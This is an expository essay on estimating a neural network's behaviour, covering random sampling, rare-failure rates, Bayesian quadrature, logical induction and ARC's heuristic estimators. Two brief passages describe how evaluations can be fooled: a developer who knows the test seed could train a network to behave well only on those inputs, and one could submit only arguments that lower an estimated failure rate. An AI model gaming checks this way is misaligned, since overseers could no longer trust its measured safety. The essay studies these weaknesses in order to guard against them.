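An engineer who can't prove that a forecast is the best available can still compare it with the network's outputs so far. Suppose the network takes 100 yes-or-no values as input, and the engineer has run it on 10,000 different inputs and got a 1 on 7,000 of them. Most people would expect about 70% of the remaining 10³⁰ or so inputs to give a 1 as well. That expectation depends on a further assumption, because the weights determine the output on each input separately. The assumption might concern how the engineer picked the inputs, what kind of function the network computes, or how well similar forecasts have done in the past.

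### Random sampling

Let p be the fraction of all inputs on which the network outputs 1. If the engineer draws N inputs independently at random, the fraction of 1s in the sample has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of the sample fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. With p near 50% and 10,000 runs, this is √(0.25/10,000), or 0.005, so the sample fraction falls within 0.01 of p about 95% of the time. For an output that can be any number, the variance of the output across inputs replaces p(1 − p) in the formula.

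This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so ten thousand runs are as informative about an average over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs as about one over 2¹⁰⁰. The formula also holds for every network, including one built to mislead, provided nobody could foresee which inputs the engineer would draw.

The estimate improves slowly, because halving its error takes four times as many runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on estimating the behaviour of neural networks, gives an example in *Competing with sampling* (2025) of a circuit whose average output is 0.49 when a rough argument predicts 0.5. Detecting that difference takes about 10,000 runs, at which point it equals two standard errors. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 would take 100 million runs.

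### Failures too rare to show up

If a network fails on a fraction r of inputs, the probability that N random runs all miss the failures is (1 − r)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−rN). With 10,000 runs, this probability is 37% for a failure that happens once in 10,000 inputs and 99% for one that happens once in a million. An engineer who has seen no failures in N runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/N, which is 0.03% for 10,000 runs. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

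The standard error is misleading here. The engineer doesn't know p and would normally use the observed fraction instead, and an observed fraction of zero gives a standard error of zero.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure, r, takes even more runs than finding one. An engineer needs about 100/r runs to estimate r to within about 10%. ARC considers an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling takes roughly 10¹⁸ runs, or about two trillion years at a minute per run.

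Importance sampling can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed. The engineer draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. *And optimisation as hubris* (2024), a draft essay on why statisticians use randomness, gives the general formula. To estimate the sum of a function f over all inputs, one draws inputs y from any convenient distribution g and averages f(y)/g(y).

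Suppose the network fails exactly when its first 20 inputs are all 1, which happens about once in a million fair draws. The engineer sets each of those 20 inputs to 1 with probability 0.9. By the author's calculation, 12% of runs then fail, and the engineer weights each failure by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 millionths. Ten thousand such runs estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error under 3%. But the engineer has to know which 20 inputs matter. If the engineer changes the odds for 20 others, the 10,000 runs will almost certainly include no failures.

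### Error bars with a fixed seed

Engineers usually choose inputs with a pseudo-random number generator, and its seed, such as 42, determines all 10,000 of them. The network determines the outputs, so the sample fraction follows from the specification, just as the true average does. The error of the estimate is therefore a fixed number, so the claim that the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth with 95% probability is itself made under logical uncertainty.

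One defence of the 95% is that it describes the choice of seed. If the engineer rolled dice to pick the seed, the only remaining worry is whether the generator's sequences are good enough substitutes for random ones. Suppose the generator is computationally pseudorandom with a margin of 0.001, and consider a test that turns a sequence into 10,000 inputs, runs the network on them, and outputs 1 if the sample fraction is more than 0.01 away from p. The test can contain the value of p as a constant even if nobody knows that value. Under true randomness, about 5% of samples would be misleading in this way. If the class of tests covered by the margin includes this one, the share of misleading seeds can be at most 0.1 percentage points higher.

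Many everyday generators aren't designed to meet this standard, and people trust them mostly because they have worked well for decades. Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, counts the effectiveness of pseudorandom number generators among the reasons that newer methods of numerical integration find it hard to compete with random sampling. (Monte Carlo is the usual name for methods based on random sampling.)

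An engineer who typed 42 as the seed also has to assume that 42 isn't one of the misleading 5%. This is reasonable if the developer paid no attention to that seed, but not if the developer knew it in advance, because they could then have trained the network to behave well on those 10,000 inputs and badly everywhere else.

Someone can also cheat by choosing the seed, but this does less harm. A person who tries about 20 seeds can expect to find one whose estimate is off by more than 0.01. By the author's calculation, even the worst of all 2³² seeds of a typical 32-bit generator would give an estimate off by only about 0.03. So it matters much more that the developer finishes the network before anyone picks the seed than that the person picking it is honest.

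### A prior over functions

The statistician Anthony O'Hagan argued in *Monte Carlo Is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987) that the probability shouldn't come from the choice of inputs. His two objections were about integrals, but they apply equally to a network's average output.

One objection is that the estimate depends on a distribution that has nothing to do with the network. Two engineers could run the same inputs and see the same outputs, yet report different averages because they drew the inputs from different distributions and so weighted them differently. The likelihood principle holds that conclusions should depend on the data only through how probable each hypothesis makes the data. The estimate conflicts with this principle because how an engineer picks the inputs doesn't change what the network does with them.

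O'Hagan also objected that Monte Carlo ignores where the sampled inputs lie. If a sample of three contains the same input twice, the estimate counts that output twice, although the repeated run provided no new information. Similarly, an engineer may learn less from two nearly identical inputs than from two very different ones.

The Bayesian alternative treats the function as the unknown. The engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions that the network might compute, and updates it on the runs. The result is a probability distribution for the average. A common choice of prior is a Gaussian process, like the one that describes infinitely wide random networks. Let f be the list of observed outputs, K the table of prior covariances between them, and z the list of prior covariances between each of them and the average. If the prior mean is zero, the average has a normal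 distribution with

mean = zᵀK⁻¹f and variance = v − zᵀK⁻¹z

where v is its variance before any runs. This method is called Bayesian quadrature. The formulas contain nothing about how the engineer chose the inputs, and running an input twice changes nothing.

When the prior suits the function, the Bayesian estimate can be much more accurate than one from random sampling. For example, the prior for a function of one number between 0 and 1 might be Brownian motion, in which the function starts at 0 and moves up and down in small independent steps. After 100 evenly spaced runs, the Bayesian estimate of the function's average has a standard deviation of 0.0029. By the author's calculation, 100 random points would typically give an error of 0.041 on functions of this kind, about 14 times as large.

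An unsuitable prior can make the error bars far too small. The function sin²(100πx) has an average of 0.5 but equals zero at every one of the 100 evenly spaced points. The engineer would conclude that the average is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, which is off by more than 170 standard deviations. Using 100 random points instead would give about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.035. Monte Carlo error bars hold for every function, on average over the random draws, while Bayesian error bars hold for the points actually used, but only on average over functions drawn from the prior.

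### Is the prior arbitrary?

Anyone who thought such rapid oscillation possible should have used a different prior, as a Bayesian can reply. But choosing that prior is hard, because nobody knows how to express reasonable beliefs about a network with billions of weights as a table of covariances.

How much the choice of prior matters depends on the question. For yes-or-no outputs, suppose the engineer assumes that the network outputs 1 on each input independently, at some unknown rate, and initially considers all rates equally likely. After 7,000 ones in 10,000 runs, the engineer's distribution for the rate has a mean of 0.700 and a standard deviation of 0.0046, which is also the Monte Carlo standard error. If another engineer starts with a strong leaning towards tiny rates (a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 1), their means after the same runs differ by less than 0.0001.

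The two engineers disagree most about rare failures. If neither has seen a failure in 10,000 runs, the first gives the next input about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the second gives it about 1 in a million. The runs give no reason to prefer either estimate. The prior therefore has the most influence on the estimated probability of rare failures, which random sampling leaves unsettled.

These calculations don't require random inputs either. The engineer would get the same 0.700 from running the first 10,000 inputs in numerical order, since the prior treats all inputs alike. But those inputs all begin with 86 zeros, so it would be rash to assume they represent the rest. Even a Bayesian has a reason to draw inputs at random, because doing so makes it more reasonable to treat them alike.

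Owen also notes that methods based on Gaussian processes commonly take a number of operations proportional to n³ for n runs. This is a problem for functions that are easy to compute, but much less so for large language models. With 10,000 runs, n³ is 10¹², far fewer than the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations that a single forward pass took in the earlier example.

The number of input variables is a more serious obstacle. With 100 yes-or-no variables, a new input typically differs in about 31 places from even the closest of 10,000 inputs chosen at random. Bayesian quadrature can do much better than sampling only if outputs are still noticeably correlated at that distance. Dunbar and Aaronson's infinitely wide networks provide ready-made covariances, but these describe networks before training. Owen does think the Bayesian approach could improve on classical methods in places where they are weak.

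### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Logical induction gives influence to any rule that a fast program can follow, according to how well bets based on that rule have done. It doesn't require a chosen table of covariances. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with numerical methods, which give probabilistic answers to particular questions, while logical induction assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language.

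The setting is an imaginary stock market. Each day, a *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a finite list of proved sentences. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, and so on, which give each sentence a price from 0 to 1. A share in a sentence pays out like the $1 tickets in the betting argument, so the share's price serves as the sentence's probability.

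A *trader* has a strategy for each day that sets how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day. The number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

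A trader's cash and shares on day n have one value for each way of marking sentences true or false that propositional logic allows, given the sentences proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

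A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. Each day, their algorithm admits more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, and it limits how much each can lose. It combines the traders' orders into one large trade, then searches for prices at which that trade can make almost no money, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

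### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

The result closest to "a probability of 0.7" concerns sequences of sentences with no pattern that a fast trader could use. A *divergent weighting* is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. It selects infinitely many sentences, some perhaps only partly. The weighting is *generable from the market* if a polynomial-time program can write each wₙ as a continuous formula in the prices up to day n.

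Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that the underlying theory can each either prove or disprove, and let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is provable and 0 if not. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every divergent weighting generable from the market,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The theorem is that if a polynomial-time program can write out φₙ when given n, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p in this sense, then

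Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The proof constructs a trader that would exploit any other prices. If the price of φₙ repeatedly fell below p by some fixed amount, the trader could buy at those times, never holding more than one unsettled share in total. The trader's purchases are a generable weighting, so in the long run a fraction p of them would pay off. Each would cost noticeably less than p, so the profits would grow without limit while the possible loss stayed bounded. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, rules out prices that are repeatedly too high.

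### Applying it to a network

Suppose the network accepts inputs of any length, so that the sentences "the network outputs 1 on input k" form an endless list, and suppose it outputs 1 on 70% of inputs. The price of the kth sentence on day k doesn't settle at 0.7. A trader has enough time to run the network on input k, so a weighting can select exactly the inputs that give a 1. The frequency of 1s in that selection is 1, so the sequence isn't pseudorandom.

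Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if a polynomial-time program can list an endless series of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. Here the program runs the network on input k and writes down either "the network outputs 1 on input k" or its negation, whichever is true. The prices therefore approach the correct answers, 0 or 1.

A larger network doesn't help if its size is fixed, because a polynomial time limit still leaves ample time for a forward pass, as it did for Kosoy's estimators. The theory applies even less well to a network with exactly 100 yes-or-no inputs, because there are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations and a theorem about limits doesn't constrain the probabilities for a finite list.

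Doubt lasts only if the computation needed to answer the questions grows faster than the computation available to the traders. Suppose that network n has n yes-or-no inputs, and that a polynomial-time program produces its weights, perhaps by running a training procedure with seed n. Let φₙ be the sentence "network n outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs". Trying every input takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than any polynomial-time trader can do once n is large enough.

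A trader could still estimate the fraction of 1s by sampling. With n² runs, the standard error would be about 0.5/n, and the trader would make money if prices didn't reflect clear results. Suppose instead that every fraction is too close to half for sampling or any other fast method to help, and that 60% of the sentences are true. If no generable weighting selects sentences with a different frequency of truth, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 0.6. Each sentence's price eventually goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has proved or disproved it.

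This 0.6 is a frequency over a sequence of networks, so an engineer with only one network still has to choose a reference class.

The example of the sampling trader suggests a different way to justify an error bar computed with a fixed seed. Traders in this market are deterministic programs, so they must sample with pseudo-random numbers. Their estimates would gain influence in the market because similar estimates had proved accurate, which requires neither true randomness nor choosing a prior.

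A smaller budget would allow doubt about a single forward pass. For example, network n could have n² weights while traders got time proportional to n. Garrabrant and colleagues say their construction also works with linear-time traders, though the resulting market would lack some of the properties they prove.

*Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the polynomial time limit on traders rather arbitrary. It states that the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) of an ordinary logical inductor form another logical inductor, which even traders with exponential time cannot exploit. Those traders could count all 2ⁿ outputs of network n, so doubt about its average would not last. But these prices come very late. The price for n = 6 comes on day 2⁶⁴, or about day 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

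### When a good forecast has a bad record

A record can also mislead when many answers depend on the same hidden fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%. Yet those forecasts will look far too low after a billion true sentences in a row, and far too high after the next false cluster.

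If thousands of similar prompts all depended on one intermediate result, ten thousand runs of a network might contain only as much information as ten. Random sampling avoids this problem for the average over all inputs, because independent draws include each cluster of similar prompts in the right proportion. It doesn't help an engineer who takes prompts in the order that users send them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a logical inductor, the gap between the average price and the average frequency of truth shrinks to zero on any generable selection of sentences where feedback comes soon enough. Roughly, a polynomial-time machine must be able to work out each answer before the market prices the next sentence in the selection. An engineer who runs the network after every forecast gets such feedback, but not when the forecasts are about averages over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, because the count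 could not be finished in practice.

### Running time and guarantees

Logical induction is not a practical method for engineers. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal". They give no definite running time for their own algorithm because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a deadline by which its price will be close to 1. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for the theories in question.

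A more basic limitation is that the criterion, like inductive coherence, does not constrain prices on any finite set of days. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, and it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore gives an engineer no reason to trust the price on any particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. They note that its central idea, consulting many experts and rewarding those who predict well, is now common in practical statistics. A simple version of that idea has a finite guarantee, and an engineer could use it on a network's runs.

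A forecaster can combine M forecasting rules by giving them equal weight at the start. Before each run, the forecaster uses the weighted average of the rules' probabilities as the forecast. After the run, the forecaster multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that rule assigned to the actual output. The mixture's probability for the whole record is the average of the M rules' probabilities for it, so it is at least 1/M of the best rule's. If a forecast's penalty is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it assigned to the actual output, the mixture's total penalty exceeds the best rule's by at most log₂M.

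With 1,000 rules, the mixture's total loss exceeds the best rule's by at most 10 bits, regardless of the number or order of the runs. In the earlier example, an engineer who always says 0.7 has a total loss of about 8,800 bits over 10,000 runs, and one who checks the hidden node has a total loss of about 6,800. If the 1,000 rules include the one that checks the node, the mixture's total is at most 6,810. This guarantee doesn't require random inputs or a true prior. But it covers only the total over the runs already made, so the next forecast could still be poor. The mixture may also do badly if all the rules are bad.

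### Trusting an argument for its record

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, approach uncertainty about mathematics through arguments instead of records. They criticize systems like logical induction for learning to rely on good arguments only because such arguments have done well before. In the earlier example of an output node with a large positive bias, the bias is a reason to expect mostly 1s, even if nobody has ever run the network. Some trader in the market will bet on that basis, but other traders will follow every other fast rule, including absurd ones. Prices reliably reflect the good argument only after its bets have succeeded, and they would reflect an absurd rule just as readily if its bets had done as well.

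Christiano and colleagues give the example of twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. One reason to expect infinitely many is that mathematicians have already found a great many. Another is an argument that predicts roughly how often such pairs should occur, unless mathematicians have overlooked some structure that changes the answer. ARC similarly notes that if a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, the engineer can infer that there is some reason for this, but can't learn the reason from the runs.

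A defender of logical induction can reply that records help people tell good arguments from bad ones. The argument about twin primes is more convincing because its predictions, after some corrections, appear to match the counts. Christiano and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a method that accepts sound arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones.

The record can also come from other networks. A trader who has made money by using arguments about biases to bet on thousands of small networks can bet those profits on a new one before anybody runs it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

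This reply is convincing when there is plenty of feedback. An engineer who can check thousands of forecasts seems to lose little by trusting whatever has worked. The reply is much weaker for a failure that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, because no trader is likely ever to collect on a bet about when it will happen. Arguments that did well on networks small enough for a full count may also fail on much larger ones. Someone who needs a probability for such a failure therefore needs a way to judge the argument itself, without relying on a track record.

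## Probabilities argued from structure: the presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity from its definition alone when they can't calculate it exactly. As Christiano and colleagues describe the method, mathematicians first deduce whatever they can. If the answer depends on how two quantities are related and they know nothing about the relation, they treat the two as independent. They revise the estimate if someone later finds a connection.

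This default is the *presumption of independence*. It replaces E[XY], the average of a product, with E[X]E[Y], the product of the averages. For two events, it multiplies their probabilities. The mathematician Terence Tao stated essentially the same rule in a 2012 blog post. Christiano and colleagues keep the rule unchanged and are looking for a program that could apply it to any formally stated question, including questions about neural networks. Such a program would work from a network's weights instead of sample runs, so it might estimate failure rates far too small to measure by sampling.

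### Twin primes and a hash function

About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/ln²N, and there would be about N/ln²N pairs of twin primes up to N, or about 5,200 for N equal to one million.

The two events are connected. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Assuming independence gives a probability of (2/3)², or 4/9, that neither number is a multiple of 3, but the true probability is 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36. Multiplying the factors for all primes gives about 1.32, which is the upward correction of roughly 30% that Christiano and colleagues report.

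The corrected estimate is quite accurate. Primes are more common among smaller numbers, so applying the formula to each x separately is more accurate than using its value at N throughout. By the author's calculation, this predicts about 8,250 pairs below one million, and the actual number is 8,169.

SHA-256, a public function that programmers use to check whether a file has changed, is closer to a neural network because it is a fixed calculation that anyone can run, though not on every input. Its output is always 256 bits long, and Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. The specification determines the answer, but finding it by brute force could take 2²⁵⁶ runs.

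Their estimate uses the presumption of independence three times. They follow the probability of each intermediate bit through the function, treating the inputs to every operation as independent, and find that essentially every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Treating the 256 output bits as independent then gives each input a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. Finally, they treat the outputs for different inputs as independent, so the probability that at least one of them is all zeros is

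1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Trying one input without success would lower this probability by only about 2⁻²⁵⁶. They say an argument that changed it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

### A circuit with a shared input

A small circuit shows how the method can go wrong and how a revision can repair it. Its layout is the author's own, but it gives the same estimate and the same true value as an example by Christiano and colleagues. It has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and it computes

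A = (z₁ or z₂) and not z₂
B = (z₂ or z₃) and not z₂
output = A xor B.

The xor gate outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. The simplest estimate treats the two inputs to every gate as independent. Each "or" is then 1 with probability 3/4, and "not z₂" with probability 1/2, so A and B are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 with probability

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64.

The true figure is 16/64, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give a 1.

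The estimate overlooks two connections. The first is within A and within B. When z₂ is 1, "z₁ or z₂" must be 1 and "not z₂" must be 0. A is therefore 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 3/8, and the same is true of B. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate for the output to 24/64. The second connection is between A and B, which are both 0 whenever z₂ is 1.

Considering the two values of z₂ separately accounts for both connections. If z₂ is 1, the output is 0. If z₂ is 0, A equals z₁ and B equals z₃, which are independent, so the output is 1 half the time. The average of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, or 16/64. This follows a rule in Tao's blog post, which is to treat events as independent after accounting for whatever connects them.

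The number of cases doubles with each additional shared input, so splitting into cases with 100 shared inputs would take as much work as running the circuit on every possible input. Practical methods therefore track selected correlations instead, as cumulant propagation does for groups of two or more quantities.

An argument about structure can be useful when the event is rare. Suppose someone proves that a circuit outputs 1 only if 20 intermediate values are all 1, and each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the values seem unrelated, the estimated probability is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If someone then shows that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should double. The reasoning would be no harder with 256 values, but sampling would need around 2²⁵⁶ runs.

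### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues are looking for a program they call a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments and efficiently produces a best guess of the quantity. They compare it to a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A proof checker establishes nothing about the statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator always gives a number. Neither program has to find the arguments itself.

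Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable estimate for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, which makes the estimate for Y 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring it back to 90. With proofs for all 20 digits, the estimate should equal the true sum, 78.

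The 2022 paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
3. It respects proofs, so a proof that X is at least 0 can serve as an argument that keeps its estimate of X from being negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimates either.
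6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

An estimator can easily violate one of them by accident. Suppose it always chooses the midpoint between the best bounds anyone has proved. If A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them, it gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

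Presuming independence can also conflict with respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. Setting it to zero by default gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible, because a square can't be negative. Here the repair is to notice that X and Z are probably related through Y. If they have no other connection, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. For relations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues did not know a repair that avoids an exponential amount of extra work.

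### Chance and defeasibility

An estimate of this kind can be wrong by chance. At a density of about one twin prime pair per 100 numbers, Christiano and colleagues expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but they would not be surprised by none or several. If each number has an independent 1% chance of starting a pair, the probability of no pairs is 37% and that of four or more is 2%.

The author counted four, more than estimated. This seems to be partly luck and partly because the estimate was too low. A more exact density and the 30% correction raise the expected number to about 1.6, which makes the probability of four or more about 8%.

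The estimate might also depend on a connection that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues call this *defeasibility*, because a new argument can defeat the conclusion. For example, the only primes that differ by one are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Without that fact, the reasoning used for primes that differ by two would predict about N/ln²N such pairs up to N, and so infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

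The probability of 1 allowed for chance but not for the possibility that the argument had missed something. This is why they say a heuristic estimator need not be calibrated. If its arguments often miss a connection, far fewer than 99% of the claims to which it gives 99% might be true.

Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance of a solution without using the proof, so we can compare their estimate with the truth. They treat numbers of the form aⁿ + bⁿ and perfect nth powers as unrelated. For n = 4, they get 2.8%. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the fact that doubling or tripling a solution gives another one lowers it to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%.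 These revisions are modest, and a solution remains unlikely after each one.

For n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists and predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

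An overlooked connection can matter a lot when the estimate is very small. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving at the same speed in random directions. Treating the balls as independent, they estimate that the chance of most being on the left after 20 seconds is extremely close to 50%, with a difference from 50% that shrinks exponentially over time. But the balls can all stay on the left for a long time if they all happen to move almost parallel to the centre line. The probability of this shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵ with time t, so it eventually accounts for most of the difference. The independence estimate is therefore still excellent for the overall chance but badly wrong about its tiny difference from 50%.

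ARC's example of a catastrophe with an estimated rate of 10⁻¹⁸ has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its three conditions share a hidden cause and always occur together, which would make the true rate one in a million. By the author's calculation, the overall probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

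The engineer would therefore need to know how often such arguments miss something important. A track record on small networks may not show this, and the evidence from mathematics is also limited. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn readers not to take the figure too seriously. Because the problems are unsolved, the estimate indicates how widely the method applies but can't show how often it is right.

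### When a valid argument makes the estimate worse

A correct new argument can make an estimate less accurate. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2.

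The estimate gets worse here by bad luck, but on average the proof improves it. When A is +1, B and C have four equally likely combinations. The error grows in one and shrinks by 1 in each of the other three. Valid steps also made the estimate worse in Kosoy's licence plate example.

Someone who chooses which arguments to present can consistently make an estimate less accurate, which would otherwise take bad luck. Suppose a sum has 100 such terms, 50 equal to +1 and 50 equal to −1. Proofs for the positive terms alone would move the estimate from 0 to 50, although the true sum is 0 and every proof is valid. A developer who wants a low estimate of a model's failure rate would have a reason to submit only the arguments that lower it.

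Christiano and colleagues (2024) leave open whether the estimator itself should detect this kind of selection. One suggestion is to penalise an argument for every computation it contains, so that a short explanation scores better than a long list of hand-picked results. The penalty would help people choose which arguments to submit, but a misleading set could still skew the estimate.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

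A reasoner who expects, on average, to raise an estimate later should raise it now. Reasoners who follow the laws of probability do this automatically, because their current estimate equals the expected value of their later estimate. Christiano and colleagues propose a similar rule for heuristic estimators. Under this *principle of unpredictable errors*, an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They tried to make the principle precise in two ways.

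The subjective approach uses the estimator's predictions about itself. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The *iterated estimation* property is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the square roots, the estimate is 90.5 after the first proof. If the estimator is then used to predict its own estimate after the second proof, without being given that proof, the prediction should also be 90.5. The second proof will lower the estimate to 90, but this can't be predicted from the first proof. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires the estimator's expected correlation between its error for Y and its estimates of other quantities to be zero, provided that those estimates use only arguments from Π.

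Both properties seem reasonable, but they are little help in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate, even if its other estimates made no sense. The properties also do not directly constrain its answers to simple questions, because every equation they provide contains the estimator's own code.

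The objective approach replaces the estimator's predictions about itself with an actual average over many quantities Y, drawn from some distribution. An estimator is *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − G(Y | Π))X] = 0.

If X is always 1, this means the errors average to zero. More generally, it means adding a multiple of X to the estimates can't reduce their mean squared error. Trevisan and colleagues put a similar limit on the correlation between a forecast's errors and each test.

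Linear regression can combine several predictors into an estimate that is accurate with respect to all of them, so this approach looked promising. Christiano and colleagues tried it on two problems and ran into difficulties with both.

One problem was to estimate the average product of n normal variables with mean zero. For four variables, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j, the exact answer is

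C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

with one term for each way of pairing them up. For 20 variables, the sum has about 655 million terms. An argument might quickly calculate a large part of this sum by exploiting a pattern, and another argument might calculate a different part. To combine the two by regression, one has to know how many terms they share. The paper proves that working this out is #P-hard, as exact counting is for networks. Its authors conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine such arguments accurately. Sampling can estimate the overlap, but their method may need exponentially many samples when two arguments cover nearly the same terms.

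The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all such choices. Different presumptions of independence give estimates based on the row totals, column totals or the total of the whole table. Regression over tables of random normal numbers combines the three by adding the row and column estimates and subtracting a multiple of the whole-table estimate.

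A 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight zeros has a permanent of 0. The row and column estimates are also 0, but the whole-table estimate is positive, so the combined estimate is negative, which is impossible for a table with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate gives the correct answer, 0. Christiano and colleagues find this formula natural for tables without negative entries, but it fails their test of accuracy, which favours the combined estimate.

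They considered the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation. Accuracy depends on which collection of problems one averages over, and that choice seems arbitrary. An engineer with one network would again have to decide which other networks to group it with. They concluded that accuracy did not adequately formalise the principle, and they had no replacement that satisfied them.

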